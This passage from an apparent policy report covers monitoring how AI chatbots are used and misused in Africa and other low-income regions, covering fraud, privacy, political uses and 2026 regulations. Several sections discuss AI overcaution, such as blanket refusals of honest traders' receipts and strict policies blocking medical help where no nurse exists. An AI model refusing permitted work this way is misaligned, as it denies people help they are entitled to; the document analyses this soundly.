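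Shared phones are a problem for every method that treats an account as one person. In the records of the teachers' chatbot in Sierra Leone, three colleagues sharing a phone could look like a single teacher with unusually wide interests. An ethnographer, who spends months or years watching and talking to people, would see the phone change hands. The fieldworkers in rural Punjab and the Eastern Cape reached people whom online studies leave out. Because they worked in a few villages, they could establish that a practice existed and why, but not how many people in the country shared it.

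People can also be harmed by a conversation they took no part in, like the trader who receives a forged payment notice. They may tell a phone company, the police or a journalist, but the AI provider will seldom hear of it directly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, relies largely on news reports that people submit, and the OECD's incident monitor also works from news articles. Neither is likely to record a harm that no journalist covers. A low-income country may have few entries because it has few reporters, or because few of its stories are in languages the editors read. A lack of entries is therefore weak evidence that a kind of harm doesn't happen, though an entry is good evidence that it can.

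Official reports have similar gaps. About a quarter of the African countries INTERPOL surveyed did not reply. Its figures also depend on victims going to the police, and people who lose a few dollars may not think the trip is worth the bus fare.

A free hotline can collect complaints too small for the police or the newspapers. GiveDirectly's call centre and Jacaranda's helpdesk could collect some of these, but they serve people who are already in a programme. A public hotline would need staff who speak the local languages and know which follow-up questions to ask. Some patients in Ghana don't know that their medical advice came from a machine, so they wouldn't report it as a failure of AI. The staff would have to ask where the advice came from.

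Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor because a business can run a copy without telling anyone. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve a thousand customers and another may sit unused. Researchers could visit randomly selected firms in Nairobi and ask which models they run and for what purpose, but that would not reach criminals. To find misuse, investigators would have to start with the victims and work back from the messages they received.

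### From a new group to a changed safeguard

Suppose Clio groups 600 conversations from a month's sample from Ghana under the title "Write mobile-money payment messages". The title could describe shopkeepers writing receipts or fraudsters forging payment notices.

The analysts first need to check that the requests in the group really belong together. Authorised staff could read a small sample with help from someone who knows Ghanaian English and Twi, then write a fixed question to count such requests each month. Anthropic already sends groups that reveal misuse to its safeguards team. It also needs to decide who should receive groups that might reveal a failure or a benefit.

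Local researchers would then talk to traders, mobile-money agents and a network's fraud-line staff, without trying to trace any of the 600 users. Fraudsters would be unlikely to explain themselves, but their victims may have kept the messages. Suppose the researchers learn that honest traders put their shop's name on a receipt, while forged notices copy a network's name and invent a new balance. They estimate that 540 of the 600 requests were honest and 60 were for fraud.

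Someone now has to weigh the harm against the benefit. Suppose each honest request saves a trader about 50 cents' worth of time, and one forgery in five succeeds and costs the victim $40. The fraudulent requests would cause about $480 in losses, while the honest ones would save $270 worth of time. On these invented figures, refusing all the requests looks right.

But a fraudster can copy a genuine notice by hand. If nine in ten would do so if refused help, a complete refusal would prevent only $48 of losses and cost the traders $270. Under a narrower rule, the chatbot might refuse only to imitate a network's notice. If this stopped 50 of the 60 fraudulent requests and wrongly turned away 20 honest ones, it would prevent about $40 of losses and cost traders $10. The narrower rule is worthwhile under either assumption, while the complete refusal makes sense only if AI is essential to most of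 the frauds. The field inquiry therefore has to find out how fraudsters worked before they had a chatbot.

The new test should contain pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as whether the message carries the shop's name or the network's. Ghanaian writers could write them in English, Twi, Pidgin and mixtures of these, and mobile-money customers could judge which results would fool them. The evaluators would count both the forgeries the model wrote and the legitimate receipts it refused to write, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score if only forgeries counted. They would also keep some pairs unpublished and out of training data.

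The developer could then train the model to decline forgeries and offer a receipt in the shop's own name instead. Before releasing the change, the developer would run the new test along with the old ones to check that the model still explained to worried customers what a genuine notice looks like. Afterwards, analysts would keep using the fixed question to count requests and compare the counts with calls to the fraud line. If the requests fell but the calls did not, the fraudsters would probably have moved to another model, found wording that the question missed, or gone back to copying notices by hand.

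## Who decides what is monitored and which new uses count as misuse?

In the invented Ghanaian case, the developer chose to read some traders' conversations and then chose which payment messages to refuse. Nobody asked the traders about either decision. Many would probably accept both if fraud fell, but they might feel differently if the conversations were about a marriage.

### Private questions and the staff who can read them

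GiveDirectly tells people in Rwanda who sign up for its chatbot that staff may review their conversations, and it acknowledges that this is in tension with the privacy users value. The charity anonymises the data before analysing it, but its call-centre staff also watch for signs of danger and can contact the person. Someone must therefore be able to link a conversation to a name or number. This is reasonable, since a woman who writes that her husband has threatened her may need a call.

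The chatbot answers messages about self-harm or abuse with a fixed reply asking the user to ring the call centre. This prevents bad advice in an emergency, but people who chose a chatbot to avoid telling a human then have to tell one anyway, and some will give up. GiveDirectly says it is still learning how to handle such cases and has asked for advice.

Consent at enrolment also has limits. A recipient who agreed in November, expecting to ask about livestock, may by March want to ask about an affair. The charity could remind people that their messages are monitored before sensitive conversations, but those who heeded the reminder would say less, and the records would then understate the most private uses. A husband or neighbour mentioned in a conversation has not consented at all. The messages also pass through WhatsApp and a ChatGPT-powered service built with another company, Turn.io, so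 the conduct of people outside the charity matters too.

### What a hostile government could do with a table

Country-level usage figures can put people at risk even though they contain no names. In 2023, Uganda passed a law that punishes same-sex acts with life imprisonment. Suppose a provider reported that Ugandans had asked about same-sex relationships 3,000 times in a month, 900 of them in one university town. The police could not identify anyone from these figures, but they could focus on the town and demand a list of local customers who had connected to the chatbot, or search students' phones. A minister could also cite the figures as a reason to block the service.

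Phone networks can often see which service a customer contacts, and they also carry the text of any question sent to a text-message chatbot such as AfriGPT. Some governments can already search phone records nationwide, as Mali's can with its surveillance platform. Minimum group sizes protect individuals from being singled out, but they do little to protect a group that the government wants to punish as a whole.

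More detailed usage figures are more helpful but also easier to misuse. A breakdown by language could help a provider notice that a neglected minority gets poor medical answers, but it could also show a hostile government that the minority often asks about asylum. To reduce this risk, the provider could publish local figures on farming but only worldwide figures on sexuality, religion and political dissent. It would have to apply the same rule to every country, because withholding local figures for just one would draw attention to that country.

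Researchers and police often need the same data. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that an American privacy law bars companies from giving personal communications, even anonymised ones, to foreign authorities unless the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the United States. The law obstructs a Kenyan regulator who wants to check how a chatbot treats Kenyans, but it also keeps Ugandan police from getting a student's conversations from the company.

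Local privacy law can also make data harder to use. To comply with Kenyan law and other countries' limits on moving data, a research group in Kenya had to use federated learning, which trains a model without moving the data off people's devices, along with blockchain cryptography. Dias argues that anonymising the data could have given similar protection at a fraction of the cost.

### A candidate who could not be arrested

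In February 2024 the exiled Belarusian opposition put forward a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar as a candidate for parliament. Opponents of the government risked prison, and the opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya pointed out that the chatbot could not be arrested. It reportedly used OpenAI's technology. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule against building applications for political campaigning and suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

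American voters lost little under the rule, because Phillips could speak for himself. In Belarus, the same rule would have blocked a candidate the opposition invented because real candidates could not campaign safely.

Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison when his party played a speech in his cloned voice at an online rally in December 2023. The party said it had based the speech on notes he passed to his lawyers, and it labelled the voice as AI. The speech let Khan's supporters hear from a leader whom the authorities had kept off the air. But the practice also made forgeries easier to believe. Shortly before the next election, a fake recording circulated in which a candidate from his party appeared to call for a boycott.

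After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the journalism organisation Connectas began publishing news read by two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana. Real reporters gathered the news but did not have to show their faces while the government was arresting journalists. A ban on AI-generated presenters would stop this use as well as propaganda channels that rely on them.

The requests behind these cases could look much like those of the companies that ran fake news sites in Malaysia and France. But in these cases, Khan's party said he had agreed, the audiences knew the speakers were artificial, and known organisations backed the content. A provider could ask for proof of this before allowing an exception. However, a Venezuelan reporter who sent in a passport would create the record that the artificial presenter was meant to avoid. A well-known organisation abroad could vouch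 for its reporters instead, though this would not help an unknown campaigner working alone.

Ordinary uses can break the rules too. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. This is sensible where people can find a professional, but read strictly, it would also forbid a service that helped a parent in a village with no nurse decide whether a child's fever was an emergency.

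### Providers, governments and users

It is practical for providers to decide, because they can see patterns across accounts and countries and act within hours. They can also resist local abuse, as Claude did by refusing in the Bangui case. But a Ghanaian trader has no vote over how a company in San Francisco is run, and may have no way to appeal if it refuses to write a receipt. The company has reason to be too strict, because it would lose almost nothing by refusing and could be embarrassed by a fraud.

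A Ghanaian regulator would have a better claim to speak for both the trader and the fraud victim. It could also hear complaints from people who have never used a chatbot. But in Belarus and Venezuela, users need protection from the authorities. Even a well-meaning institution can overreach. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority*, which covers talks in Lomé, Togo, warns that leaders who treat AI only as a security problem may respond heavy-handedly.

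Leaving the choice to users makes sense when they bear most of the risk. An adult with no doctor can reasonably decide that imperfect advice is better than none, if they know it came from a machine. Some patients in Ghana don't know this. Leaving the choice to users also makes less sense when the use harms someone else, such as a trader who loses $40 to a payment notice forged with a chatbot.

It therefore seems reasonable to give users the most say over private advice, and local institutions more say when a use hurts the user's neighbours. A provider should still be able to refuse to help a government persecute people. A campaign that a court considers incitement, but that its supporters see as dissent, is still a hard case. At a minimum, a provider could tell people which rule they have broken and have someone who knows the country hear their appeal.

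### What developers must do in late 2026

Laws and voluntary agreements settle some of these questions, but mostly for the places that wrote them:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What developers should watch | Use in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Binding, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Whether the system keeps meeting the Act's requirements | No duty to report incidents outside the EU |
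| EU AI Act: the most capable general models | Binding since August 2025 | Large-scale risks and serious incidents | Relevant if the risk reaches the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents | A disaster abroad can count |
| New York's frontier AI law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
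| White House accord | Voluntary | Capabilities, alignment and whether controls work | No specific commitment |
| New Delhi commitments | Voluntary | Patterns of use, and performance across languages and cultures | Yes, especially in the Global South |

The EU AI Act imposes the strictest monitoring duty. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must collect and analyse evidence about how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. They can use evidence from Kenya, but they must report serious incidents to the authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred, so under the Act there is no authority to receive a report of an incident in Kenya. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

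Appropriation complicates matters further, because whether a system is high-risk depends partly on the purpose its provider intended. A tool designed to help judges interpret the law would count as high-risk, but a general chatbot normally would not. If a Spanish court used ChatGPT as Padilla did in Cartagena, the court might count as the provider under the Act, because it had changed the system's purpose. It would then have to monitor the new use, despite knowing much less about the model than OpenAI does.

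California's law covers much rarer harms. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as certain kinds of incident that could each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The victims need not be Californians, so the law could cover a chemical attack in Lagos that a model helped to plan. It would not cover thousands of small mobile-money frauds or a text message that left out a warning about honey.

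Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

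The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could also find that every control works as intended without checking whether anyone had tested the model in Hausa. Controls on weapons would protect Hausa speakers too, but they would not reveal a new local fraud.

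Of these measures, only the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments ask companies to pay particular attention to the Global South. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI joined the commitments in February 2026 (The Asia Group, *The Big Picture*). The two commitments are to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

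The promise about usage data has a narrow stated purpose, which is to inform policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. A company could keep it by publishing a report on office work that left out users' questions about sick children. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish usage figures by country, so they may not have to do much more. India's technology minister gave no timetable and named nobody to check compliance when he announced the commitments, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

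Five months later, the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, still described multilingual testing as limited. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Adding languages would not be enough on its own. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that a health test translated from English may not cover the questions Indians ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West. They want companies to publish detailed results and to accept evaluators the companies have not chosen.

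None of these measures legally requires a developer to look for new uses outside the regulator's territory. The New Delhi commitments come closest, but they are voluntary. According to Digital Watch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the summit that "there is no penalty of not being safe."

Developers also face little pressure to withdraw a product that does not help people. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* calls for procedures to discontinue AI tools that fail to respect people's rights. Under its own condition, GiveDirectly will not expand the chatbot unless it measurably improves recipients' economic outcomes. That would stop a useless service from spreading, but it could also stop one that helps people in non-economic ways.

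### What an African institute would cost

African governments could produce their own evidence instead of waiting for companies to produce it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found meaningful work on AI safety in only five African countries and no dedicated safety institute in any of them. Orembo proposes a shared institute built on existing African Union policies on data and AI. It would include civil-society groups, which often learn of harms before officials do.

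Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that working through the Africa AI Council would be quicker to start and cost less than setting up separate national bodies, which could take one to two years or more to build. The Council, set up by an alliance of 40 African countries, would first convene existing experts, then create a permanent task force to test models and advise governments.

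According to Dias, initial funding for AI trust and safety was about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, while the 2025 allocations for safety institutes were $82 million in the United States, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. A report launched in Nairobi in May 2026 proposed a $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa, according to iAfrica (2026). An equal split among 54 countries would give each $3.7 million, about half of Brazil's figure. A single institute that received the whole fund would have more than twice the American allocation, although it would have to pay for much besides testing. The fund has no money yet, and AlgeriaTech notes that the African Union's AI strategy sets no continental budget.

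Running the tests may be one of the smaller costs. Dias cites a Stanford project that compared 30 models across 42 scenarios. It paid $38,001 for access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time on open ones. If that time cost $3 an hour, the total would be about $96,500, or a twentieth of India's $2 million. That excludes the salaries of people who can design such tests and the months of local work needed to adapt them. To adapt one test of bias for India, for example, researchers had to check and rewrite the questions, have people judge whether they fitted local life, translate them into seven languages, and check the translations.

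Where detailed tests are too expensive, Dias suggests first checking a company's procedures, such as how it handles complaints and documents its training data. However, a company can have excellent procedures and an AI system that still gives bad advice in Twi.

An institute would also need access to the models, and existing institutes rely on companies' consent. An African government could require access by law, but Dias warns of diplomatic backlash. The EU's rules for overseas companies provoked threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid would find it much harder to resist such pressure. Governments acting together would have more bargaining power, though Africa is still a small market for paid AI.

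Governments can take a less confrontational route by writing monitoring requirements into public contracts. A new network of research groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America, launched at the New Delhi summit, is preparing guidelines for governments that buy AI. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier reported failures in each language and paid for a local complaints line. Such terms would not cover patients who use ordinary ChatGPT on their own phones.

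A regional institute would need different kinds of trust for testing and monitoring. It could test a model's Hausa with invented questions, without seeing any citizen's conversations. To learn what Hausa speakers do with the model, it would need usage data, which some of its member governments might want for their police. Its founders could bar it from holding conversations or account records, but let it receive regional usage totals and send researchers to ask willing users for more detail. A government could still pressure the researchers, but the institute would have no stored conversations to hand over.
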